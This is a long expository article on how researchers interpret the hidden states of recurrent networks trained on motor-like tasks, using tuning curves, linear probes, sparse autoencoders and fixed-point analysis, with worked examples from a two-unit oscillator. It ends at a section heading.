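# Interpreting the internal states of recurrent networks trained on motor-like tasks

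## What is a motor-like task, and what inside the network needs interpreting?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its activity at each moment depends partly on its activity the moment before. This feedback lets it produce output that changes over time even while its input stays constant. In a motor-like task, the output resembles what a nervous system must produce to move a body, such as a steady rhythm or the burst of muscle activity behind a reach. Neuroscientists use networks trained on such tasks as models of the motor cortex, a region of the brain's surface that sends many of the commands for voluntary movement to the spinal cord.

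Researchers can record every unit of a trained network and read the strength of every connection, which nobody can do in a brain. They still have to work out what the activity means. A network may use hundreds of units to turn a simple input, such as which target to move to and when, into an output such as commands to six muscles, and nobody specified what each unit should do.

### The tasks

The simplest common task is to produce a sine wave at a commanded frequency. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the network receives a constant input ω and has to output sin(2πωt). In *Opening the Black Box* (2012), Sussillo and Barak gave a 200-unit network a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies. Because the input is constant, the network has to generate the oscillation itself.

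Delayed reaching copies a standard experiment with monkeys. The network receives the position of one of several targets and must wait for a go signal before starting the movement. The delay separates preparation from movement, because the network already has the target's position but must hold its output still.

Other tasks use recordings from real muscles as the target. *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues, 2015) trained networks to reproduce the electrical activity of two monkeys' upper-arm muscles during 27 different reaches. The inputs were again simple, consisting of a set of constant levels for each reach and a "hold" signal whose release started the movement. Cycling tasks use a repeating movement instead of a single reach. In *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, for example, the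 networks generate the muscle activity of cycling at different speeds.

Unlike the networks in all of these tasks, a network that controls a simulated body receives feedback about the effects of its output. Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026), in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, connected networks of 128 units to a model arm with six muscles. At every 10-millisecond step, the network receives 17 numbers: the target's two coordinates, the go signal, the hand's position 70 milliseconds earlier, and the length and velocity of each muscle 20 milliseconds earlier. It therefore always acts on slightly outdated feedback, as an animal does. In walking tasks, the network controls a whole simulated body in the same way and has to keep it upright and moving.

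### The network equation

Most of these networks follow one equation or a close relative of it:

τ dx/dt = −x + J r + B u, with r = h(x) and z = W r

Here x is a list of N activations, one for each unit. The function h turns each activation into that unit's output, or rate, r, and usually flattens out so that the output can't grow without limit. The entry in row i and column k of the matrix J is the strength of the connection from unit k to unit i. The inputs are u, and B holds their weights onto the units. The term −x is a leak. If all other terms were zero, each activation would decay towards zero, losing about 63% of its value in a time τ, the time constant. The network's output is the readout z = W r, a weighted sum of the rates.

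*Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of models of movement control, describes a version of the network with noise and a constant offset for each unit. Shahbazi and colleagues used gated recurrent units, in which additional learned weights set how much of the old activity is kept at each step. The ideas below apply to these versions too.

The hidden state is the list of all unit activities at one moment. (Some papers plot x and others r, but since r follows from x, the choice rarely changes the picture much.) We can treat this list as a point in a state space with one axis per unit, and the point traces a path over time. The hidden state is central because, leaving noise aside, the present state and future inputs determine everything the network will do. The network's earlier history matters only through its effect on the present state.

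Much of the activity in state space has no immediate effect on the output. If a change v in the rates satisfies W v = 0, the readout does not change, and all such directions together make up the null space. A network with N units and M outputs has a null space of at least N − M dimensions, so the arm-controlling network, with 128 units and six muscle commands, has at least 122 dimensions of activity that do not immediately affect the muscles. The connections in J can still carry activity out of the null space a moment later. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes such output-null patterns as essential to the computation as a whole. According to Almani and colleagues, the preparatory activity of motor cortex lies in output-null directions, which would explain why an animal can prepare a reach during the delay beforehand without making it.

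A space with 200 axes can't be plotted directly, so most analyses begin by reducing the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the network's hidden states from every time step and condition and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. A few of them often account for most of the variance. Sussillo and Barak, for example, plotted all 51 oscillations of their 200-unit network in three components. But PCA ranks directions only by how much the activity varies along them, not by whether they affect the output or drive the next state.

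### A network of two units

A very small example makes most of this concrete. Take two units that obey

dx₁/dt = −b x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁

with b = 12.57 per second, and read out only x₁, so that z = x₁. This is the standard equation with no input and with h(x) = x. Each unit excites itself with weight 1, which cancels the leak, and the two units act on each other with weights −τb and τb.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²x₁/dt² = −b² x₁, which also describes small swings of a frictionless pendulum. If the network starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then x₁ = cos(bt) and x₂ = sin(bt). Because b is 12.57, or about 2 × 2π, the output completes two cycles per second. In state space, the network's state follows a circle because x₁² + x₂² stays constant. The starting point determines the circle's radius.

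The null space here is the x₂ axis. Changing x₂ does not affect the output at that instant, but the network could not oscillate without it. The output is zero at both 0.125 and 0.375 seconds, but it is falling at the first time and rising at the second. The value of x₂ distinguishes the two moments, since it is +1 at the first and −1 at the second.

The first equation also gives x₂ = −(1/b) dz/dt, so the second unit is the velocity of the output, apart from a constant factor. Does this unit represent velocity, or is it just the other half of a mechanism that makes a rhythm? The question matters more in a network of several hundred units, where a researcher might find one that follows the speed of the hand and want to know what that shows about how the network works.

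### What training settles and what it leaves open

Researchers train these networks in two main ways. In supervised training, they specify the correct output at each moment, measure the error, and use calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter it. For a recurrent network, this means tracing each weight's effect back through all the earlier time steps, a procedure called backpropagation through time. They then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process many thousands of times. The error can also be measured on an effect of the output. Shahbazi and colleagues penalized the distance between the simulated hand and its target, so the network had to learn which muscle commands would bring the hand there.

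The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward for how well the movement went, not a correct answer. The network tries commands, and training makes those that lead to more reward over the whole movement more likely. Typically, a second network learns to estimate how much reward will eventually follow from a command in a given situation. Almani and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the usual way to train networks that control detailed bodies, including in studies of locomotion.

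Neither method says how the network should do the job. Sussillo and Barak made the point about supervised training in particular: it specifies the function to perform and leaves open the way of performing it. The two-unit oscillator shows how wide the opening is. Replace x₂ by a unit y that is ten times as active, and adjust the connections to suit:

dx₁/dt = −(b/10) y

dy/dt = 10b x₁

The output is identical, so no measure of output error can distinguish the two networks. But the circle traced by the internal state has become an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. PCA would now attribute 99% of the variance to the unit that the readout ignores, whereas before the variance was split equally between the two units.

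Larger networks have even more of this freedom. Sussillo and colleagues trained two kinds of network on their muscle recordings, one with additional penalties that favored simple solutions and one without. Both reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with a normalized error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other, but their internal activity was very different. Such penalties (the arm-controlling networks had some too) push the hidden activity in a general direction, such as towards being smooth or small, without prescribing what any unit should do. This makes a network harder to explain, but it also makes the comparison with brains interesting. Sussillo and colleagues took the constant input levels for each reach from recorded preparatory activity, but they trained their networks only to produce the muscle activity, not to reproduce neural responses. Any resemblance to motor cortex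 they found afterwards was therefore not a target of training.

### How the dispute arose

The disagreement about what such activity means began with recordings from monkeys, before most of these networks existed. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, recorded single neurons in motor cortex while monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of eight targets around it. Of the 323 neurons active in the task, 241 fired most strongly for movements in one preferred direction and progressively less for directions further from it. A regular relation like this between one neuron's activity and a movement variable is called tuning. Preferred directions differed between neurons and the tuning curves overlapped, so Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that many neurons together produce a movement in a given direction.

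Over the next two decades, other researchers found more variables that were related to neural activity. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists direction, speed, force, muscle activity and posture. But the same activity was often related to several variables at once, and these relations changed between tasks or even during a single movement.

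In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?*, Fetz (1994) worried that experimenters typically selected neurons with a recognizable relation to the task and passed over those with complicated responses, which made explicit coding look more common than it was. He also drew on early simulations of neural networks, whose hidden units showed diverse patterns in relation to the output units. If a network can perform its task with such units, it is less surprising that many cortical neurons match no obvious variable.

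The main alternative treats motor cortex as a dynamical system, one whose present state drives its next state. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), this idea was in the literature by 1992 but was difficult to test without recordings from whole populations of neurons. Its popularity dates from 2012, when Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, set two equations against each other. In the first, the firing rate of each neuron n is a function of movement parameters:

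rₙ(t) = fₙ(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

In the second, the rates of all the neurons together determine how those rates will change, with some help from external input:

dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t)

On this second view, the cortex generates the movement, and tuning is a by-product. As evidence, Churchland and colleagues reported that population activity rotates in state space during a reach, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement. The rotation resembles the way a pendulum's state circles in the plane of position and velocity. They found it with jPCA, a method for finding planes in which activity rotates. A stronger version of the hypothesis adds that the input u is negligible once a prepared movement is under way. Critics have interpreted the rotations differently and have doubted that the account extends to dexterous or interrupted movements. Yin and colleagues still call the mechanism a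 matter of debate.

A trained recurrent network obeys an equation of the second kind by construction, whereas for motor cortex this is a hypothesis. It is still an open question whether describing the network in terms of movement variables explains anything further about it. On a representational reading, the hidden state carries information about direction, velocity, force or something less familiar, and researchers use tuning curves or probes (simple models trained to predict a variable from the hidden state) to find out which. On a dynamical reading, the hidden state matters mainly because the next state is computed from it. Researchers then look for the rules that govern how the state changes, often starting from fixed points, the states at which activity stays constant.

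The two-unit oscillator satisfies both of Churchland and colleagues' equations because x₂ is a function of the output's velocity and also half of the rule that generates the output. Units in larger networks need not do both. One unit may follow velocity closely without influencing anything else, and another may be essential to the movement but match no named variable.

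## What can tuning curves, probes and learned features show?

Researchers looking for movement variables in a trained network often begin by fitting a formula to each unit's activity separately, as Georgopoulos and colleagues did with neurons in monkeys.

### Tuning curves

For reaches in different directions, the usual formula is a cosine. Let Rᵢ be the average activity of unit i during a reach to a target at angle θ. A least-squares regression over all the reaches finds three constants for the unit:

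Rᵢ = b₁ + b₂ sin θ + b₃ cos θ

The last two terms sum to a single cosine with height k = √(b₂² + b₃²), and the angle at which it peaks is the unit's preferred direction. For example, if b₁ = 10, b₂ = 3 and b₃ = 4, k = 5. The unit's activity peaks at 15 for reaches at about 37 degrees and falls to 5 for reaches in the opposite direction.

A longer formula follows activity through time. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, used this one:

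R(t − s) = a₁ + |V(t)| (a₂ + a₃ sin θ + a₄ cos θ) + a₅ (a₃ sin θ + a₄ cos θ)

Here |V| is hand speed and s is the time lag between the unit's activity and the movement. The a₂ term allows the unit's activity to vary with speed in any direction. The a₃ and a₄ terms give the unit a preferred direction, whose effect grows with hand speed. With the final term, activity can also depend on direction while the hand is still, as it must be during the delay before a reach.

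The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the unit's activity that the formula accounts for. Adjusted R² is slightly lower to account for the number of constants. A high value shows that the unit's activity varies regularly with the movement under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show which variable matters. In a straight reach from a central point, the directions of the target, velocity and initial acceleration are all the same, so a unit tuned to one is tuned to all three.

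### Linear probes

A probe reverses the prediction. Instead of predicting one unit from the movement, it predicts a movement variable y from all N units at once:

ŷ(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + w_N r_N(t) + c

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant c to minimize the squared difference between ŷ and y, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the probe combines all the units, it can recover a variable that is spread across them even when no single unit looks tuned to it.

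This flexibility also lets a probe fit noise. With 200 weights, it can usually match 200 arbitrary numbers exactly, so only its accuracy on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting, is informative. For movements, the held-out data should consist of whole trials, because neighboring time steps are nearly identical, and testing a probe on steps adjacent to those it was fitted on is almost the same as testing it on the fitting data. Holding out an entire reach direction is a harder test, because the probe then has to work on a movement unlike any in its fitting data.

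Good accuracy on held-out data shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover the variable. Baselines help to test whether training put the variable there. One baseline is a probe on the raw inputs. A reaching network receives the target's position, so a probe that recovers the target from the hidden state may show only that the input arrived. Another baseline is a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Random recurrent connections mix the inputs and retain a fading trace of the recent past, which can be enough to recover many variables. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a large network that controls a robot arm. On held-out attempts, probes on the trained network detected every concept tested, such as whether an object had been grasped. A probe on an untrained copy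 of the part that produces the robot's actions performed at chance.

A perfect probe score can mean little, as the two-unit oscillator of the previous section shows. Its second unit's activity is proportional to the output's velocity, so a velocity probe with weights of 0 on the first unit and −12.57 on the second has an R² of exactly 1, even for oscillations much larger or smaller than those it was fitted on. In the version of the network whose second unit is ten times as active, the second weight becomes −1.257 and the R² is still 1.

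An untrained network of this kind would do just as well. If h(x) = x, the network equation gives

dz/dt = W(−x + Jx + Bu)/τ

For a constant input, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the unit activities plus a constant, whatever numbers J contains. A perfect probe for the output's velocity therefore exists for random connections too. (When h is curved, as in most networks, the velocity still depends only on the hidden state and the input, though no longer in an exactly linear way.)

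The probe also cannot show which units the rhythm depends on. Suppose we give the oscillator a third unit, which closely follows x₂ but sends no connections to the other units. A probe could read velocity from either x₂ or the third unit, but the rhythm would stop only if we removed x₂. We need interventions to tell such units apart, and a later section covers them.

### A reaching network with good decoding and unstable tuning

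Michaels and colleagues showed that the same gap between decoding and mechanism can arise in a network that learned its own solution. Their network had 200 units with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. Its inputs were the sine and cosine of the target's angle and a hold signal, and it received no feedback. The hold signal ended after 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds, and the network then had to output the horizontal and vertical velocity of a 300-millisecond reach in one of 13 directions. Training also penalized high average activity, large input and output weights, and complicated paths through state space, but it did not require any unit to have a preferred direction.

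The trained network's normalized error was below 0.1%. Michaels and colleagues analyzed it with methods earlier researchers had used on motor cortex, and the results looked much like those from motor cortex. When they fitted the longer velocity formula to each unit's activity from the go signal to the end of the reach, the mean adjusted R² was 0.63, similar to published results for monkey neurons. The best time lags also varied widely between units, as they do in monkeys, although the network has no fixed lags between its units and the movement.

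The units' preferred directions were fairly stable late in the delay but began to change rapidly soon after the go signal. Some units kept the same tuning from delay to movement, some had unrelated tuning in the two periods, and others inverted, becoming most active for the directions they had previously responded to least. The later in the movement Michaels and colleagues measured a unit's tuning, the less it resembled the unit's tuning at the start, and the same was true in recordings from a monkey. They found no sign of two separate populations, one that keeps its tuning and one that reverses it.

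A formula with one fixed preferred direction can still have a high R² for such units, because matching the largest changes in activity raises R² the most. Three example units had R² values above 0.8, even though the fitted curves missed their repeated rises and falls. The formula could therefore have a mean R² of 0.63 and still get the behavior of many units wrong in important ways.

Michaels and colleagues also tried the population vector, a classic method for decoding movement from motor cortex. It gives each unit an arrow Cᵢ of length 1 that points in the unit's preferred direction, as found by the cosine regression over the whole reach. At each moment, it multiplies every arrow by the amount that the unit's activity exceeds its average, and adds up the results:

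P(t) = Σᵢ (Rᵢ(t) − bᵢ,₁) Cᵢ

An arrow counts in reverse when its unit is less active than average. In the reaching network, the sum of the arrows over each movement pointed close to the true reach direction. When Michaels and colleagues added up the vectors step by step, the resulting paths largely matched the intended ones.

### Why decoding works without stable tuning

How can fixed preferred directions decode the activity of units whose preferred directions keep changing? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Write d for an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the reach, and let pᵢ(t) be the tuning of unit i at time t, as an arrow that may turn and change length. Leaving aside changes in activity that are common to all directions, which cancel over the course of the movement, the population vector is

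P(t) = Σᵢ Cᵢ (pᵢ(t) · d)

The average of pᵢ(t) over the movement is kᵢCᵢ, because Cᵢ comes from a regression on that same average. The average population vector is then Σᵢ kᵢ Cᵢ (Cᵢ · d). If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, this sum points exactly along d, no matter how much each pᵢ turned during the movement.

Recovering the path from moment to moment asks for more. The deviations of different units must also roughly cancel at each time, and in a large and varied population they often do. Take two units that both prefer rightward reaches on average. At some moment, one prefers a direction 60 degrees above right and the other a direction 60 degrees below it. Added together, their tuning is still to the right, only half as strong. (The neuroscientist Terence Sanger described the mathematics of this property in 1994, as Michaels and colleagues note.)

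The training target also meant that a velocity probe was bound to succeed, because the network's readout is itself a set of linear weights that turns the rates into velocity with almost no error. Michaels and colleagues concluded that accurate decoding does not necessarily reveal how the underlying circuit works. This example strongly supports their conclusion, because a researcher who took the decoder as a model of the network would wrongly picture 200 units with steady preferred directions.

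Recordings from motor cortex show a similar mismatch. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025), two monkeys pushed on a fixed handle, and the force of the push set the height of an icon on a screen. Although force was nearly the only thing that varied in this task, correlations with force were generally very small across about 2,100 neurons. Some neurons followed force only when it changed quickly, and others only in parts of some trials. Force could still be decoded accurately from the whole population.

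A prosthesis decoder has to identify what a paralyzed person is trying to do, and it can do so without a correct account of how the cortex controls movement. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which electrodes record from motor cortex, a projection reduces the recordings to a few dimensions, and a decoder turns these into the movement of a cursor or another device. The decoder may be a recurrent network or a Kalman filter, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the movement as new activity arrives. Electrodes pick up somewhat different neurons from day to day, but aligning the low-dimensional activity across days preserves performance better than leaving the decoder fixed. Representative communication speeds have risen from about 18 words per minute with attempted handwriting to between 62 and 78 with attempted speech. Michaels and colleagues, whose results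 count against the representational view of motor cortex, called that view indispensable to the development of prosthetics. They added that newer decoders were starting to include a model of the dynamics.

### Sparse autoencoders

Tuning curves and probes can find only variables that a researcher thought to test, whereas sparse autoencoders learn features from the activity itself. The usual motivation for using them is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more quantities than it has units by giving each quantity its own direction in state space and letting the directions overlap. A single unit then responds to several quantities, so its tuning looks confusing even if each direction has a clear meaning.

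The autoencoder learns m features, usually many more than the number of units. It first computes how active each feature is in a hidden state r, then rebuilds the state from those activations:

f = ReLU(E r + e)

r̂ = c + f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … + f_m g_m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and e are learned encoding weights and offsets, c is a learned constant, and each gᵢ is a direction of length 1 in state space. Training minimizes

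‖r − r̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, more strongly for larger λ. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for patterns of success and failure in a robot's controller, allows 64 of its 2,048 features to be active at once.

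If training succeeds, it shows that a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild the activity. The directions have no names at first, so researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and working out what those moments have in common.

The oscillator shows that even a perfect reconstruction may leave the features undetermined. When its hidden state moves around a circle of radius 1, four features pointing right, left, up and down rebuild every state exactly, with at most two active at a time. Their activations sum to an average of 4/π, or about 1.27, over a cycle. Rotating all four directions by 30 degrees keeps the reconstruction exact and the average at 1.27, so the two sets score equally on the training objective, but only the first lines up with the output and its velocity. With eight evenly spaced directions, the lowest possible average falls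 to about 1.05. The penalty on total activation therefore favors dividing the cycle into short stretches, and a researcher might end up with a feature for "near the top and falling" where the equations contain two smoothly varying quantities.

### Learned features in robots and recurrent language models

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder fitted to the hidden states of a recurrent network trained on a motor-like task. The closest results come from non-recurrent robot controllers and from recurrent networks that process language.

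The robot controllers are vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They use the current image and the instruction, and carry no hidden state from one step to the next. Ahmed and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three of these policies, with four times as many features as the studied layer had dimensions. Before looking at any activity, they fixed a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator could label every moment with these concepts. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and the feature was active in a large enough share of the concept's occurrences. The name then had to pass the same test on held-out attempts, with a precision of at least 90%.

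On one of the three policies, OpenVLA, the held-out attempts included a task that the autoencoder had never seen, and many of the names still fit their features on the held-out attempts. Ahmed and colleagues could name nothing when they applied the same procedure to individual units, random directions or features learned from an untrained copy of the policy. On the other two policies, the learned features had a smaller advantage for motion concepts, because the part of the network that produces the actions already has coordinates that track those concepts. Variables close to the output are easy to find by any method, as with the velocity readout of the reaching network.

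The untrained copy is an important control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores of how interpretable a feature is can look the same for random networks as for trained ones. Ahmed and colleagues' stricter rule did separate them, but it keeps only the features that match a list drawn up beforehand and provides no information about the rest, a limitation Fetz would have recognized.

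An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activity accurately but still miss information the network needs for its task. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of one layer with its reconstruction and let the robot continue. In two middle layers of OpenVLA, the reconstruction accounted for more than 99% of the variance, yet the success rate dropped from 68% to almost zero. OpenVLA selects each command from a fixed set of values, and Jin and colleagues think that small errors changed which values were selected and then accumulated as the robot moved. Another policy, π0.5, outputs continuous commands and still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts. Errors in a recurrent network's reconstructed hidden state could also accumulate from one step to the next, so studies that use this method on motor-trained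 networks should check whether the network still produces the right movement after the replacement.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied language models that have a recurrent state. The state is a matrix, and each new word or word fragment adds a simple matrix to it. Young trained an autoencoder whose features have the same form as these additions, so that one feature can replace one update. In the main model, replacing an update with the matching feature disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested. In a larger model from the same family, the replacement did no better than chance. The method depends on these separate updates, which the standard equation for motor networks does not have.

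### Do the same features come back?

If a feature reflects something real in a network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activity should find it again. In Young's language model, fewer than 1% of individual features had a close match when training began from different random numbers, though the numbers of features of each broad type stayed similar. Ahmed and colleagues found that two autoencoders trained on the robot model OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of their named features. This figure isn't directly comparable with Young's, because leaving out unnamed features probably removes many of the unstable ones.

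The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activity with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words). The activity came from ordinary language models, which are neither recurrent nor trained on motor-like tasks. For one type of autoencoder, only 2% of features closely matched those of the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The smaller runs still reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the large one, so low error can coexist with different features, as in the oscillator.

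Ghosh and colleagues summarize earlier work that suggests a reason. Features that change from run to run tend to lie together in small subspaces that recur across runs. Different runs therefore pick out the same important part of the activity but divide it into different features. The four directions on the oscillator's circle have this ambiguity. A claim about a subspace may therefore be reliable even when a claim about one feature inside it is not.

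### A sparse method for motor activity

The closest relative of the sparse autoencoder in motor research is sparse component analysis, which Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, applied to monkey motor cortex and to a recurrent network trained on several tasks. It also balances reconstruction against sparsity, but looks for a small number of factors instead of a large dictionary. If X holds the activity of every neuron at every time, the method finds factors XU and a matrix V that rebuilds the activity from them, by minimizing

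‖X − XUV‖² + λ₁|XU| + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖²

(This leaves out a weighting that keeps periods of low activity from being ignored.) The middle term is the sum of the factors' absolute values, which favors factors that are active only part of the time. The last term favors factors that occupy directions at right angles to one another.

Suppose one process is active first and another later, each with a strength of 1. If each factor follows one process, the factors' absolute values add up to 1 at every moment. If the factors mix the two processes equally, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower when the processes are kept apart. Both solutions would satisfy PCA equally well if the processes had the same variance. The argument fails when the processes overlap for more than about 58% of their duration, and the method then tends to mix them.

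The method separated factors for preparing a reach, carrying it out and holding the arm in place afterwards, without being given the time when each trial's delay ended. It also recovered factors that the multitask network reused in different tasks. Amematsro and colleagues used it on their force recordings and found groups of factors that became active only for particular kinds of control, even when the force was the same. A tuning curve or probe for force would not have revealed those groups.

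### Detecting failures

These methods are appealing in large part because they work from recorded activity alone, without requiring an equation for how the network's state changes. Sparse autoencoders also need no labels until researchers name the features. The methods can therefore be fitted to very large networks. Jin and colleagues, for instance, learned 32,768 features for each OpenVLA layer they examined.

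Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to warn of a robot's failures. Their monitor tracks how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off, and combines these into one score. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used the full activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On the other policies the two monitors usually performed similarly, so the features add little detection power. The advantage of using features is that the score can be split into named parts. In one failure, the feature for closing the gripper became active although no feature for grasping or lifting the bowl did.

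These explanations are still crude. A language model diagnosed each failure from the record of named features, and it identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On a physical robot, the main monitors' performance could not be reliably distinguished from chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts within about two seconds, which left little activity to detect.

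## How does dynamical-systems analysis recover a mechanism?

Probes and learned features start from activity that a network has already produced, whereas the network's equation determines how the hidden state would change from any state, including those the network never visits during its task. Sussillo and Barak used the equation to work out how trained networks operate, and other researchers still follow their procedure. Almani and colleagues describe linearization around fixed points as the typical way to reverse-engineer models of movement control, and the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) presents essentially the same steps.

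### Searching for fixed points

If we hold the input u constant, the network equation becomes dx/dt = F(x), with

F(x) = (−x + J h(x) + B u)/τ

A fixed point is a state x* at which F(x*) = 0. Without noise, a network that starts exactly there stays there until the input changes.

Simulating the network forwards finds only stable fixed points, the ones that nearby states move towards. Simulating it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Sussillo and Barak therefore searched for low values of

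q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The function q is half the squared speed of the hidden state, so it is zero at every kind of fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimizer starts from some state and repeatedly adjusts it to lower q. It can end at a saddle because its adjustments need not follow the network's own dynamics.

A search can end at different points depending on where it starts, so Sussillo and Barak repeated it many times, starting from states the network had passed through during its task. In a 1,000-unit network that had to remember the last pulse (+1 or −1) on each of three inputs, 600 searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of remembered pulses. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer and closer to one of these saddles and finally crossed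 to the new memory, which is good evidence that the saddle controlled the switch. Two further fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so a search can find fixed points that play no part in the task.

### What the eigenvalues mean

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ = x − x* changes approximately according to a linear equation:

dδ/dt = A δ

A is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x*. Its entry in row i and column k is the effect of a small change in unit k on the rate of change of unit i. For the network equation, this entry is J_ik h′(x*_k)/τ, plus −1/τ on the diagonal for the leak. When a unit's output has flattened out, its slope h′ is near zero, so small changes in that unit have little effect on the others, however strong its connections.

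An eigenvector v of A is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that A v = λ v. The number λ is its eigenvalue, and a displacement along v changes in proportion to e^(λt). Over 200 milliseconds, the displacement shrinks to 37% of its size if λ is −5 per second and grows 2.7-fold if λ is +5 per second.

Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, α ± iω. The displacement then rotates in a plane, and each of its coordinates is proportional to e^(αt) cos(ωt + φ). The real part α sets the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part ω sets the speed of rotation in radians per second. For −5 ± 12.57i, the frequency is 12.57/(2π), or 2 Hz, and the oscillation decays with a time constant of 1/5 second, or 200 milliseconds. Since a cycle lasts 500 milliseconds, each peak is 8% as large as the one before. For +0.5 ± 12.57i, the frequency is the same, but each peak is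 28% larger than the one before.

(Many networks run in discrete steps, which changes the numbers but not their meaning. With 10-millisecond steps, the pair −5 ± 12.57i becomes a pair of complex numbers of size 0.95 at angles of ±7.2 degrees. At each step, the displacement shrinks by 5% and turns by 7.2 degrees. The boundary between growth and decay is then a size of 1 instead of a real part of 0.)

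The two-unit oscillator has the Jacobian

(0, −b)

(b, 0)

and its eigenvalues are ±12.57i, a 2 Hz oscillation that neither grows nor decays. In the version whose second unit is ten times as active, the entries become −b/10 and 10b, but the eigenvalues stay exactly the same. PCA gave very different pictures of these two networks, whereas the eigenvalues correctly identify them as the same mechanism.

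Eigenvectors can also distinguish units that a probe can't, such as x₂ and the third unit from the previous section, which only follows x₂. If the third unit has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, it adds an eigenvalue of −100 and doesn't change the oscillating pair. Each eigenvalue λ has a left eigenvector, a row ℓ for which ℓA = λℓ, and its entries give the effect of a small push to each unit on the corresponding pattern of activity. For the oscillating pair, the entry for x₂ is nonzero but the entry for the third unit is zero, so pushing the third unit would not disturb the rhythm. This calculation predicts the effect of a small intervention, and it is possible only because we know all the connections.

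### The sine-wave generator

Sussillo and Barak's 200-unit sine-wave generator was a harder test, because its activity moves far from any fixed point. The 51 commanded frequencies ran from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per time constant of the network, or about 0.3 to 1.9 Hz if the time constant is 50 milliseconds. For each frequency, they held the input at the matching level and started the search for fixed points from states on the resulting oscillation. Each input level defines a different system, so the fixed points found at one level do not exist at another.

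At every level, the search found one fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state traces. The four slowest oscillations also had a second one outside the loop, which Sussillo and Barak set aside. All 51 Jacobians had one complex pair of eigenvalues with a positive real part and 198 eigenvalues with negative real parts. Displacements therefore die away in most directions but spiral outward in a single plane. The imaginary part of the complex pair closely matched the commanded frequency over the whole range.

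A constant input changes the speed of rotation by moving the fixed point to a place where the units have different slopes, which scale the connections. This effect is indirect, since the Jacobian contains no term for u. If every slope fell from 1 to 0.8, for example, the imaginary parts of all the eigenvalues would fall by 20%. In the trained network, the slopes can change by different amounts, and training has adjusted the weights so that the resulting frequency follows the command. A network with h(x) = x could not change its speed this way, because its slopes are the same everywhere.

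This explanation also gives a use to something a probe could find. In the sine-wave networks of *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, the loops for different frequencies are stacked along a third direction in state space. A probe could read the commanded frequency from the position along that direction. According to the dynamical analysis, a shift in position also changes the slopes that set the speed of rotation, so the same activity both carries the command and helps to carry it out. (That paper found a similar arrangement in networks of several designs, a comparison that a later section takes up.)

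### Why the fixed point is unstable

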